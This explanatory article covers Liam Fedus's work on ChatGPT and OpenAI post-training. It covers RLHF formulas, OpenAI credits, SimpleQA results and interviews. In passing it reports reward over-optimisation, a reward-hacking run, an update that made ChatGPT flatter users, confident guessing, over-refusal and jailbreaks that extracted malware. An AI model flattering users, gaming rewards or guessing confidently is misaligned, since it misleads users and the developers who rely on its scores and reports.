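# Liam Fedus's Part in Building ChatGPT and Leading OpenAI's Post-Training

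## What post-training is and how ChatGPT was trained

William "Liam" Fedus is a machine-learning researcher who worked on the first version of ChatGPT at OpenAI and later ran the company's post-training. He joined from Google in 2022, became a vice president in autumn 2024 and then left to start his own company, according to Maginative's *OpenAI’s Post-Training Head Liam Fedus Departs to Launch AI-Powered Materials Science Startup*. Post-training is the stage where a developer determines how a language model answers people and what it declines to do, so much of a model's helpfulness and safety comes from teams like the one he led.

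Developers train language models in two broad phases. In pre-training, the first and largest, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text, mostly from the web. Post-training is all the later training that shapes how the model answers, follows instructions, reasons and refuses. Around the launch of ChatGPT, much of the interest in post-training centred on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as now just one part of post-training.

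### Why a pre-trained model makes a poor assistant

A pre-trained model continues whatever text it is given, even if that text is a question. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a set of models trained to follow instructions with a method OpenAI later reused for ChatGPT. For the announcement, OpenAI gave InstructGPT and GPT-3, the pre-trained model it was built on, the same prompt, "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 responded with four similar requests, for explanations of gravity, relativity, the Big Bang and evolution. InstructGPT answered in one sentence, saying that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back to earth.

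GPT-3's output makes sense as prediction. On the web, a line like that prompt may well appear in a list of similar lines, such as a set of exercises, where the most likely continuation is the next exercise. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, gave much the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that the model guesses at a pattern as though the prompt were text on a random web page. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the research paper behind InstructGPT, calls the pre-training objective "misaligned" because predicting a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

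GPT-3 could already do many tasks if users built their prompts carefully. OpenAI thought of its tuning as unlocking abilities the model already had, because the tuning used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pre-training, which is little for teaching a model new things.

### The ChatGPT recipe

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 with a blog post that describes the training in three paragraphs and lists Fedus in the acknowledgements (OpenAI, 2022). OpenAI started with a model from the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early that year. It said it used the same method as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data.

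The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, further training on example answers that the model learns to imitate. Human trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's side of conversations, with a model suggesting text for the assistant's replies. Some of the trainers' writing may therefore contain the model's phrasing, though OpenAI did not say how much. The company then mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue.

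OpenAI next took conversations that trainers had held with the chatbot, picked one of the model's messages at random, and had the model generate several alternatives. Trainers ranked the alternatives from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that scores new answers.

In the last stage, the chatbot wrote replies, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusted the chatbot in limited steps to make high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI repeated this process several times. Repetition matters because a reward model is trained on people's rankings of an earlier chatbot's replies, and as the chatbot changes, it starts to write replies unlike the ones people ranked.

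Ranking answers has advantages over having trainers write more example answers. Imitation trains the model token by token towards one particular reply, as Lambert explains, whereas the preference stage grades a reply as a whole and also shows the model what to avoid. People can also often pick the better of two answers when they could not have written it.

OpenAI did not publish the size of the ChatGPT data. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for the demonstrations, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. About 40 contractors did the writing and ranking. Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions of the models. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the result reflects the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly those contractors and OpenAI's researchers, and not "human values" in any wider sense.

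During InstructGPT's training, labelers prioritized helpfulness to the user, even when the user asked for something potentially harmful. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations, and left the design decisions that refusals would require to future work. By November, OpenAI was saying that ChatGPT could reject inappropriate requests. The data or the instructions to trainers had presumably changed in between, but the company did not describe how.

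### What the training computes

The InstructGPT paper's formulas are the best guide to what ChatGPT's training computed, because OpenAI described the two training methods as the same and the ChatGPT post contains no formulas.

For the reward model, take one prompt and two replies that a labeler has compared. The model gives each reply a score, r, and the loss on that pair (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

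loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and the logarithm is the natural one. The difference between the two scores thus stands for the log-odds that a labeler will prefer the first reply. The loss is small when the reward model puts the preferred reply well ahead and large when it has the order wrong.

Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine replies at a time, which is an efficient way to collect comparisons. A ranking of four replies, A above B above C above D, contains six pairs: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. Nine replies give 36. Suppose the reward model currently scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2. The difference is 1.0, the predicted probability that a labeler prefers A is σ(1.0) = 0.73, and the loss on the pair is −log 0.73 = 0.31. Had the labeler ranked B above A, the same scores would have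 given a probability of 0.27 and a loss of 1.31, and training would have pushed the two scores much harder. The loss for the whole ranking is the average over the six pairs. (As it happens, 0.73 is also about the rate at which the paper's labelers agreed with one another, 72.6%. There is a good deal of noise in what a reward model learns from.)

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero. They also had to keep all the pairs from one ranking together in training. When they shuffled the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because the same reply appeared in many pairs.

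The reinforcement learning stage then gives the chatbot a prompt x, takes its reply y, and maximises, on average,

r(x, y) − β · log( π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) )

Here π_RL(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the reply, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the supervised model assigned to it before reinforcement learning began. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and β sets its strength. If β were 0.1, for example, a reply that scores 1.2 and has become ten times as likely since the start would have a total of 1.2 − 0.23 = 0.97. If it had become a thousand times as likely, its total would be 0.51, lower than that of a plainer reply that scores 0.9 and whose probability has not changed.

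The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement, based on a limited set of comparisons. Without the penalty, optimisation will produce replies that score highly for reasons no labeler would endorse, a failure known as over-optimisation. Staying close to the starting model keeps the replies similar to the text that people ranked.

InstructGPT's full objective had a third term, which rewarded the model for still predicting ordinary pre-training text well. Ouyang and colleagues added it because tuning on customers' tasks had made the model worse at some standard language tests, a decline they call an "alignment tax". OpenAI did not say whether ChatGPT's training kept this term.

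### The weaknesses OpenAI listed at launch

The launch post lists five limitations, several of which follow from the formulas. The best known is that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but false answers. OpenAI gave three reasons this was hard to fix, the first being that reinforcement learning had no source of truth. The score r comes from a model of trainers' preferences. If a trainer cannot tell a right date from a wrong one and prefers the confident answer, that answer earns the higher score, and nothing later in the process corrects it.

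The second reason is that if OpenAI trained the model to be more cautious, the model would decline questions it could have answered correctly. A model can fail its users by refusing too little or too much, and a developer who reduces one fault tends to increase the other.

The third reason is that trainers in the supervised stage write example answers based on what they know, while the ideal answer depends on what the model knows. If a trainer writes out an obscure fact that the model never picked up in pre-training, the model cannot learn from this one example how to know such facts in general, but it can learn to answer such questions confidently. A trainer who writes "I don't know" to a question the model could have answered teaches it to claim ignorance when it knows the answer.

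ChatGPT was also wordy and often repeated that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. OpenAI attributed this to over-optimisation and to its trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive. Even a mild preference among trainers is enough to make a model consistently wordy. If they choose the longer of two otherwise equal replies 57% of the time, the loss above is smallest when the longer reply scores about 0.3 higher. Reinforcement learning then pushes the model toward longer replies wherever they raise the score, limited only by the drift penalty.

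The remaining faults were that ChatGPT was sensitive to small changes in wording, tended to guess what an ambiguous request meant when it should have asked, and sometimes followed harmful instructions. To address the harmful instructions, OpenAI supplemented post-training with a separate moderation filter to warn about or block certain unsafe content. OpenAI expected the filter to miss some cases and raise some false alarms. The company released ChatGPT as a free research preview partly to learn from users about failures it had not foreseen.

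### How post-training has widened since 2022

Some tasks do have a source of truth. A program can check whether a sum is correct or whether code passes its tests, and the result can serve as the reward in place of a score from a model of human preferences. Lambert and others named this method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in autumn 2024, in their work on Tülu 3, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI. Tülu 3's training still began with imitation and preference data, about a million examples of each, and the stage with verifiable rewards used only about 10,000 prompts.

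That stage became much more important with reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before they answer. The clearest public recipe is for DeepSeek R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to Lambert, DeepSeek first tuned a pre-trained model on more than 100,000 worked examples of reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning on checkable problems until the gains levelled off. It used the resulting model to generate about 800,000 filtered examples for another round of supervised fine-tuning, and finished with reinforcement learning that combined checkable problems with the human-preference rewards used in RLHF.

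The reinforcement learning for R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for pre-training. That share has since grown, and Lambert, who was still revising his book in November 2026, concludes that the "unlocking" view of post-training now fits light recipes better than the heavy ones used for frontier models. The view still seems to fit well at small scale. In *What Broke & Why*, a book about training runs on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 64 tries by about three, so the model had become more reliable at what it could already do.

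Flattery doesn't raise the score a checking program gives, but the program can measure the wrong thing. In one of Verma's runs, the training score held at 0.50 while the accuracy that mattered fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. No program can determine whether advice is kind or a refusal is warranted. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how developers have begun to extend the approach to such cases with rubrics, which are written criteria that a grader uses to score each reply. These graders are imperfect, and their scores depend partly on taste.

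## What OpenAI's credits and papers record

OpenAI has published little about who did what in its post-training. Its credits for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 include Fedus, and he is a co-author of a 2024 paper on how often models get facts wrong. These documents place him in particular groups and, from GPT-4 on, give some idea of his responsibilities, but they don't show how much of the work was his.

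### The ChatGPT acknowledgments

OpenAI lists 87 people at the foot of its ChatGPT launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT* (2022), without roles or job titles, and Fedus is eighth. The list is now headed "Acknowledgments", which in a scientific paper would cover people who helped but were not authors. The heading seems to mean more than that here, because the post's only named author is OpenAI, and in a copy that a blog reposted in April 2023, the list under the same heading opens with the word "Contributors".

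Fedus is listed eighth of 87 mostly because of alphabetical order. The first two names are John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Barret Zoph, who had written papers with Fedus before. The next ten run alphabetically by first name, from Christina Kim to Shengjia Zhao, and then the order breaks. OpenAI therefore put Fedus in an opening group of twelve, but his place within it depends only on his first name, and he would have been twelfth if listed as William instead of Liam.

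OpenAI did not explain in the post what the twelve had in common. Eleven of them appear under reinforcement learning and alignment in the credits of its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which came out less than four months later and groups people by task. The nine people who follow the twelve in the ChatGPT list all worked on GPT-4's web experience, and ten consecutive names further down all appear in the report under "Foundational RLHF and InstructGPT work". OpenAI seems to have arranged the ChatGPT list by kind of work too, in which case the twelve were probably the researchers who trained the chatbot.

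### What his joining date rules out

According to The Org's company directory page *William Fedus*, Fedus worked at Google from June 2016 to July 2022 and joined OpenAI that September. Maginative gives only the year he joined, so the month depends on the directory. ChatGPT came out on November 30, at most three months after he joined.

The model underneath ChatGPT finished training in early 2022. OpenAI had released InstructGPT that January, according to MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023). Fedus was still at Google for both, even if the directory is off by a month or two. He did not develop the RLHF recipe that ChatGPT reused, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* does not include him among the 14 people it credits with the foundational work on RLHF and InstructGPT.

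Fedus could have worked on what was new in ChatGPT, from the trainers' conversations to the testing. OpenAI has not said when that work began, so he may have joined partway through.

He did know the field, having led Switch Transformers at Google and co-authored a 2022 paper on instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning a model on many tasks phrased as instructions. His conference biography describes Switch Transformers as the first neural networks with a trillion parameters.

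### "The co-creator of ChatGPT"

In that biography, *William (Liam) Fedus*, the organisers of the AI conference HumanX introduce him as "the co-creator of ChatGPT". They give no source for the text, and speakers often supply such text themselves. The Org more modestly describes him as "contributing to the creation of ChatGPT" as a member of technical staff.

Calling Fedus a "co-creator" is defensible if it means he was one of the dozen or so people at the centre of the project. "The co-creator" suggests he was one of two, and nothing OpenAI has published supports that. If any one person can claim a larger role, it is Schulman. His biography at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), *John Schulman*, says he "led the creation of ChatGPT". That is also a biography, and partly in the first person, but it agrees with OpenAI's lists, where Schulman comes first for ChatGPT and is "Overall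 lead" of reinforcement learning and alignment for GPT-4.

### Data flywheel lead

The GPT-4 credits are the first from OpenAI to specify Fedus's role. They list him as "Data flywheel lead", one of 23 core contributors to reinforcement learning and alignment. His title is harder to interpret than others in the group. Zoph was overall training lead, Zhao led the reward model, and Jan Leike and Ryan Lowe were alignment co-leads.

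OpenAI did not define "data flywheel", but in the technology industry the phrase usually means a loop in which people's use of a product produces data, the data improves the product, and the better product attracts more use. For a chatbot, the data would include users' conversations and their ratings of its answers. In the ChatGPT launch post, OpenAI invited users to report bad answers through the interface and offered the chance to win up to $500 in credits for doing so. OpenAI uses the term "iterative deployment" for its practice of releasing a model, learning from its use and correcting the next version, which requires the kind of data a flywheel provides.

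If that reading is right, Fedus was in charge of turning ChatGPT's use into better training data within months of its launch. The title does not show how much of GPT-4's data came from users, or whether the loop was already working well when OpenAI trained the model.

OpenAI also lists him under five more specific headings:

- dataset contributions
- flagship training runs, with eleven others (these are the reinforcement learning runs, as pre-training has its own section)
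- the infrastructure for having one model grade another's answers
- ChatGPT evaluations
- the system card, OpenAI's document on the model's risks, and the analysis of its broader impacts

OpenAI's credits do not list him under model safety or refusals, an area that Johannes Heidecke and Chong Zhang led. This is weak evidence about what he did, since someone who contributes to datasets may well contribute examples of refusals, but it means the credits do not directly support tying GPT-4's safety results to him. The only connection to the safety work that OpenAI recorded for him was the system card.

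### The leadership of o1

By the time of o1, in 2024, Fedus had a more senior credit. OpenAI's contributions page for the model lists seven people under "Leadership" of the reasoning research: Jakub Pachocki, Jerry Tworek, Liam Fedus, Lukasz Kaiser, Mark Chen, Szymon Sidor and Wojciech Zaremba. Only Tworek has a note beside his name, "overall". The names are again in alphabetical order, by first name.

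OpenAI credits Fedus as one of seven leaders of the research on o1, without specifying which part he led. Many others helped develop the model. OpenAI also lists 21 "Foundational Contributors", nearly fifty core contributors and a longer list of contributors. Most of the original ideas presumably came from the foundational group, which does not include Fedus. He is also not in the separate list of executives, which includes Zoph and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Safety again has its own section, with its own leads, and he does not appear there.

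### SimpleQA

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. Fedus is the last of the paper's eight authors. In machine learning, the last place often goes to the senior person who oversaw the work, and the paper came out in November 2024, shortly after Fedus's promotion. But its only note on who did what is that the first two authors contributed equally.

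When it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI had raised the problem of models answering confidently when they don't know. To measure this, Wei and colleagues needed questions that were hard for models but easy to mark. AI trainers wrote questions with a single answer that would not change over time, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The trainer then looked at four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept the question only if at least one was wrong. A second trainer answered it without seeing the first one's answer, and the question stayed in the set only if the two agreed.

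As a check, a third trainer answered 1,000 of the questions. After reviewing the mismatches by hand, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty. One faulty question had two correct answers because John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was on show at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

A ChatGPT model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, "Wout Weghorst" is correct and "I don't know" is not attempted. A reply that names Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may have scored too is incorrect, no matter how much it hedges. Wei and colleagues read 300 marked replies and disagreed with two of the marks.

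The table gives some of their results. The last column, which they did not report, is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to get right. It shows how often the model answered when declining would have been better.

| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | 98% |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% | 84% |
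| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 36.1% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 0.9% | 90.5% | 99% |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 28.5% | 63.4% | 69% |

GPT-4o almost never declined. The two small models knew about equally little, yet o1-mini declined some thirty times as often as the other, so a model's readiness to guess evidently depends on more than its knowledge. SimpleQA can't show which stage of training made the difference, since Wei and colleagues tested only finished models. The way the trainers chose questions also biased the test somewhat against OpenAI's models, although the Claude models did not score high either.

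Whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better depends on what a wrong answer costs. Wei and colleagues suggest giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −p for a wrong one. A model with probability q of being right then earns, on average,

q − p(1 − q)

by answering, which is better than zero only if q is above p/(1 + p). If p is 0, as in an ordinary test of accuracy, any guess is worth making. If p is 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and if p is 9, when it is more than 90% sure. On accuracy alone, GPT-4o beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet by nine points. With p at 1, GPT-4o scores −22.6 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet −7.2. A developer who trains models to do well on tests of the first kind is training them to guess.

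To decline at the right moments, a model needs some idea of how likely it is to be right. A well-calibrated model is right on 75% of the questions where it is 75% confident. To measure calibration, Wei and colleagues asked models to state a confidence with each answer. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy, but all the models they tested consistently overstated their confidence. They also put each question to a model 100 times and measured how often its most common answer came up. Answers that came up more often were more likely to be correct. For o1-preview, the two rates were roughly equal, so the frequency of an answer was a fairly good measure of the model's uncertainty, and a better one than its stated confidence.

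All of this concerns short answers. Wei and colleagues left open whether a model that does well on them also gets its facts right in long replies.

### Guessing in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, has adopted the same scoring idea. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) sets the penalty at 1 and uses 6,000 harder questions on subjects such as law, health and software, written with the help of an automated agent. It tells models to answer only if confident, and allows no web search. Its "hallucination rate" is close to the last column of the table above, except that it counts partly correct answers as questions the model failed to get right, but not as guesses. In November 2025 GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, with a hallucination rate of 81%.

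OpenAI's rate has come down since, though not steadily. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were public. The current version has 3,000 questions, and GPT-6 Astra's rate on it was about the same, at 50%. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did worse, guessing on 59% of the questions it can't answer correctly, while the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol guesses on 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on November 17.

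Google's models guess far less. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives guessing rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, compared with 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Carbon answers 58% of the test's questions correctly and only about 5% incorrectly.

Fedus left OpenAI in March 2025, well before any of the 2026 models, so these figures don't measure his work. They are relevant to a problem OpenAI described in 2022, namely that a more cautious model will decline questions it could have answered. GPT-6 Astra cut its guessing by almost half compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Artificial Analysis found no loss of accuracy.

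## What Fedus, his colleagues and the press have said

Fedus has talked about ChatGPT's launch in several interviews, the first about three months afterwards and the latest in October 2026. He describes who made the main decisions, which OpenAI's credits don't show, and makes a few brief remarks on safety. Less is public about his months leading post-training, and some of that comes from unnamed sources.

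### How ChatGPT came to be a chatbot

When Fedus arrived, OpenAI was looking for a product to build on GPT-4. In the No Priors podcast interview *AI for Atoms* (2026), he recalled that the company had pre-trained the model but done only rough post-training. He told the story at more length that October on Brendan Foody's podcast The Frontier. 机器之心 published a detailed account of that conversation in Chinese, *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026).

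Fedus recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, showed GPT-4 to the new staff on Fedus's first day. Fedus thought it was about a year and a half ahead of anything he had seen, though it still made things up and failed at maths. OpenAI planned to release it about six months later. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so his recollection fits the September start date in The Org's directory.

The team considered a writing bot, a coding bot and a meeting bot, which would join video calls, take notes and send out to-do lists. In both interviews Fedus credits John Schulman with insisting on a general chatbot instead. Fedus and his colleague Christina Kim recalled in The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) that Schulman also had the deciding vote on releasing it early. Some colleagues had wanted to wait for GPT-4 or for something more polished, especially because Facebook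 had just withdrawn its Galactica bot for generating false research, but Altman sided with Schulman.

So Fedus credits someone else with the two main product decisions, what to build and when to release it, which is another reason to doubt that he was "the" co-creator.

### What was new in the training

Fedus told MIT Technology Review in March 2023 that OpenAI had fine-tuned ChatGPT from "the same language model as InstructGPT", using a similar method. The team had added conversational data and adjusted the training process a little. It didn't want to present the result as a big advance, but the conversational data turned out to have "a big positive impact".

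Fedus's remark about the language model is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's documents, which list GPT-3 as the base of InstructGPT and GPT-3.5 as the base of ChatGPT. He may have been thinking of a later instruction-following model that OpenAI had built on GPT-3.5. That would fit Jan Leike's statement, in the same set of interviews, that the basic models behind ChatGPT had been available to developers for almost a year.

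Fedus's colleagues agree that ChatGPT was not much more capable than its predecessors. Schulman said the models' raw abilities on standard benchmarks did not differ substantially. A speaker on OpenAI's podcast later made the same point, and said the company had only added an interface that made careful prompting less necessary.

Fedus illustrated the difference with a request for a poem in a famous writer's style. With a model that continues text, the user had to write a lead-in, for instance that someone had recently discovered a lost poem by that writer and that it began as follows. With ChatGPT, the user could just ask for the poem. Fedus called this a small thing, but a very natural one.

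In the October 2026 interview he also said that ChatGPT would not have succeeded with technology at the level of GPT-3, because GPT-3.5 gave fine-tuning and reinforcement learning a much better base. That seems plausible, but neither he nor his colleagues have published a comparison that separates the effects of the conversational data, the base model and a free website that anyone could use. He judged that the data had "a big positive impact" but gave no figure.

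Leike and Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, partly explained how ChatGPT learned to refuse requests, which OpenAI had not described in its launch post. The raters' criteria included truthfulness. Leike said the team wanted the chatbot to ask about unclear requests, make clear that it was an AI system, and refuse requests it was not supposed to fulfill. Raters ranked replies containing the phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI" highly, though nobody had put it into the training on purpose. Agarwal thought the raters had come to prefer what they saw as good practice, such as not pretending to be something you are not.

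### The private beta and the launch

OpenAI shared a prototype with about 50 friends and family members before the launch. Fedus told The Verge that about 10% of them used it every day, though he couldn't recall exact figures.

His accounts of what he made of this differ. In March 2023 he said the odds had been against a general-purpose chatbot, after so many failed attempts, but that the private beta had given the team confidence that people might enjoy it. In October 2026 he said that about 90% of the friends and family with early access hadn't much cared, and that he had taken this as a bad sign. The other 5 to 10% used the model daily and complained after every update that they had liked the previous version better, but he saw how promising they were only in retrospect. (He remembered these people as testing GPT-4, so he may have had a different group in mind.) The later account is probably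 closer to how he felt at the time, since The Verge also reports that the team saw only later that the heavy users mattered.

Schulman made the final decision with about two weeks of November left, and the team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans. In an internal poll, most staff guessed that ChatGPT would get between 10,000 and 50,000 users. The highest guess was a million, which ChatGPT passed within five days. "It couldn't even do arithmetic," Fedus said of the first version. He remembered the launch meeting, in a small room, as uneventful, and the team realised only the next day how big ChatGPT was.

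The following summer, usage fell and the team feared that ChatGPT's popularity was over. Fedus said in 2026 that usage had fallen because students were on holiday.

### "Deploy, get feedback, and refine"

Fedus made his clearest public statement on safety in the March 2023 interviews. He said that an iterative process, "where we deploy, get feedback, and refine", could produce "the most aligned and capable technology", and that new issues inevitably emerge as the technology evolves. He still supported this approach, called iterative deployment, in October 2026. His reasons were that it brings a system into contact with reality early, lets the world adapt gradually to what is coming, and shows developers where the system goes wrong.

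He also said he was proud of the data flywheel. He considered it an important achievement that the team had found predictable scaling laws for user feedback, though he gave no numbers for them. Such laws let developers forecast how much a system will improve as they scale up.

Fedus's colleagues said more than he did about whether it was safe to deploy ChatGPT in the first place. Agarwal told MIT Technology Review that the team "didn't think of this model as a completely new risk" because GPT-3.5 was already public and OpenAI considered it safe enough. Testing had found unwanted outputs from ChatGPT, but GPT-3.5 produced all of them too.

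Schulman also judged the model relative to others, and thought it could be released as long as it did better than InstructGPT and other available models on factual accuracy and safety. His biggest concern was that it made things up. He said it did seem "a bit more factual and safe", "according to our limited evaluations".

OpenAI tested the model for misuse. Leike said that everyone at the company tried to break it, and that outside groups did too. But The Verge, citing Kim, reports that two weeks before the launch the team had built much of the system without testing its security vulnerabilities, so much of this testing must have been quick. According to a press account quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, many employees who were not directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not notice that ChatGPT had launched.

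An obvious objection to releasing a model to find its faults is that it exposes users to them. Within three months of ChatGPT's release, people had got it to write songs about God's love for rapist priests and malware that steals credit card numbers. Agarwal's comparison with GPT-3.5 does not fully address this objection, because a model that is no worse per conversation does more harm in total when far more people use it. She said that ChatGPT's popularity had made known problems critical.

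Leike replied that it was very difficult to anticipate what the real safety problems would be once a system was in use, so OpenAI put a lot of emphasis on monitoring use and reacting. He added that OpenAI should still address the problems it did anticipate.

Rough arithmetic supports his point. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in a million. Fifty testers who each hold 20 conversations a day for 60 days will hold 60,000 in all, which gives them about a 6% chance of seeing the fault even once. If 30 million people, about as many as ChatGPT had gained after two months, hold one conversation each, about 30 of them will encounter it. A public release will therefore reveal the fault, but only by exposing people to it.

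An intermediate option would be 10,000 people holding 20 conversations a day for two weeks, which would give them about a 94% chance of seeing the same fault at least once. The decision is easier to defend because most of OpenAI's staff expected a launch of roughly that size. But ChatGPT was open to the public and soon had a thousand times as many users.

How much this matters depends on the fault. OpenAI began correcting ChatGPT's long-windedness within weeks, and the delay did users little harm. It also added successful jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) to the training data, and had one chatbot attack another to find more. This training can protect the next version, but it can't undo harm from malware that someone has already used.

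Feedback is also a poor guide to faults that users don't notice or that they enjoy. Fedus described the cause in The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*, a podcast transcript, where he said the reward function in ChatGPT's original training amounted to an instruction to be a friendly assistant. A year later he added that reward models of this kind mostly capture style, intent and form. If so, collecting more of this feedback will improve a model's pleasantness faster than its accuracy, as OpenAI found in 2025 when an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. "Most aligned" was therefore too strong a claim for a process that relies on what users like. The claim is more convincing where developers can also check the answers, and Fedus says OpenAI later made "huge advances" in rewarding correctness.

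Leike was the most critical of the four people MIT Technology Review interviewed. "ChatGPT fails a lot," he said, and he didn't feel that OpenAI had solved these problems. He left in 2024 for Anthropic, a rival developer, saying that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". In that remark he was criticizing the company as a whole, and he made it before Fedus took over post-training.

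Fedus said only a few sentences about safety in these interviews. On No Priors in April 2026, the host asked him about artificial general intelligence and AI systems that improve themselves. He answered that self-improvement in software engineering was happening around that time, and that AI research would follow more slowly because its experiments take longer to check. He did not bring up the risks. The host had asked mainly about timing, so the omission is weak evidence of his views, but he did not take a detailed position on refusals, misuse or loss of control in any of these interviews.

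### Taking over post-training

Fedus became head of post-training after several more senior people had left. Schulman went to Anthropic in August 2024. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, announced her departure on September 25, and that Barret Zoph's exit became public the same day. Zoph had run post-training, and Fedus had succeeded him by October. McKay's *Liam Fedus to Lead Post-Training at OpenAI as Luke Metz Departs* reported that Metz, a senior researcher, announced his departure at about the time of Fedus's promotion. Schulman, Zoph and Metz were all in the opening group of twelve on the ChatGPT list.

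The Information, a technology news site, cited unnamed sources who said that OpenAI's research organisation was in upheaval after Fedus's promotion and that several researchers had asked to change teams. This is the only critical report about his leadership cited here. The researchers may have objected to Fedus, but they may also have been unsettled by losing Zoph and Metz within weeks, or have wanted different work. Rival companies were also competing harder for AI researchers that year, which gave people more reason to reconsider their jobs.

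The team developed the models behind ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products, according to The Org. Fedus has said he is especially proud of bringing reasoning models into chat. These models were good at maths and code but awkward in conversation. He said it is a bad experience if a user asks "How are you?" and the model thinks for three minutes. The team had to get the model to judge how long to think, and to reason differently about an essay than about a maths problem.

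Every earlier model had failed one of Fedus's test questions, on quantum mechanics. He was amazed when reasoning models began to get it right and to correct their own mistakes along the way. In late 2024 he told The Verge that such models could make ChatGPT more reliable for longer tasks. He wanted ChatGPT to become something people could talk to, call and trust to work for them.

OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December 2024, the smaller reasoning model o3-mini in January 2025 and GPT-4.5 in February. All three came out while Fedus ran post-training, but he held the job for only about half a year, so some of the work must have begun under Zoph. Other teams also contributed to the models.

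### Leaving OpenAI

Fedus announced in March 2025 that he was leaving OpenAI. In a memo to colleagues, he said he wanted to work on AI for physics, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's post-training chief William Fedus departs to launch science startup*. He had studied physics before he moved into machine learning. He co-founded Periodic Labs with Ekin Dogus Cubuk, a materials researcher he had met at Google. The company runs laboratories where AI systems propose experiments and learn from the results.

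His later explanations follow from what he says about reward models. Only an experiment can settle whether a new material behaves as predicted, so Periodic uses experiments as the reward. He called chatbots "a great milestone" on the way to faster science, and said that 2022's models would have been too weak for Periodic's work. None of the reasons he gives involve a dispute with OpenAI over safety or anything else.

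OpenAI seems to have parted with him on good terms. Maginative reported that OpenAI confirmed it would invest in his new company and work with it, and that it considered the field "strategically important". It is less clear whether the investment went ahead. In June, *Former OpenAI VP launches AI startup Periodic Labs* (2025) cited a Bloomberg report, based on anonymous sources, that OpenAI was among the backers. Periodic then raised $300 million in a round led by the investment firm Felicis, according to *Top OpenAI, Google Brain researchers set off a $300M VC frenzy* (Bort, 2025). 机器之心 lists Andreessen Horowitz, Nvidia's venture arm and Jeff Bezos among the investors, but not OpenAI.

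Zoph and Metz have since gone back to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Metz would report to Zoph there.

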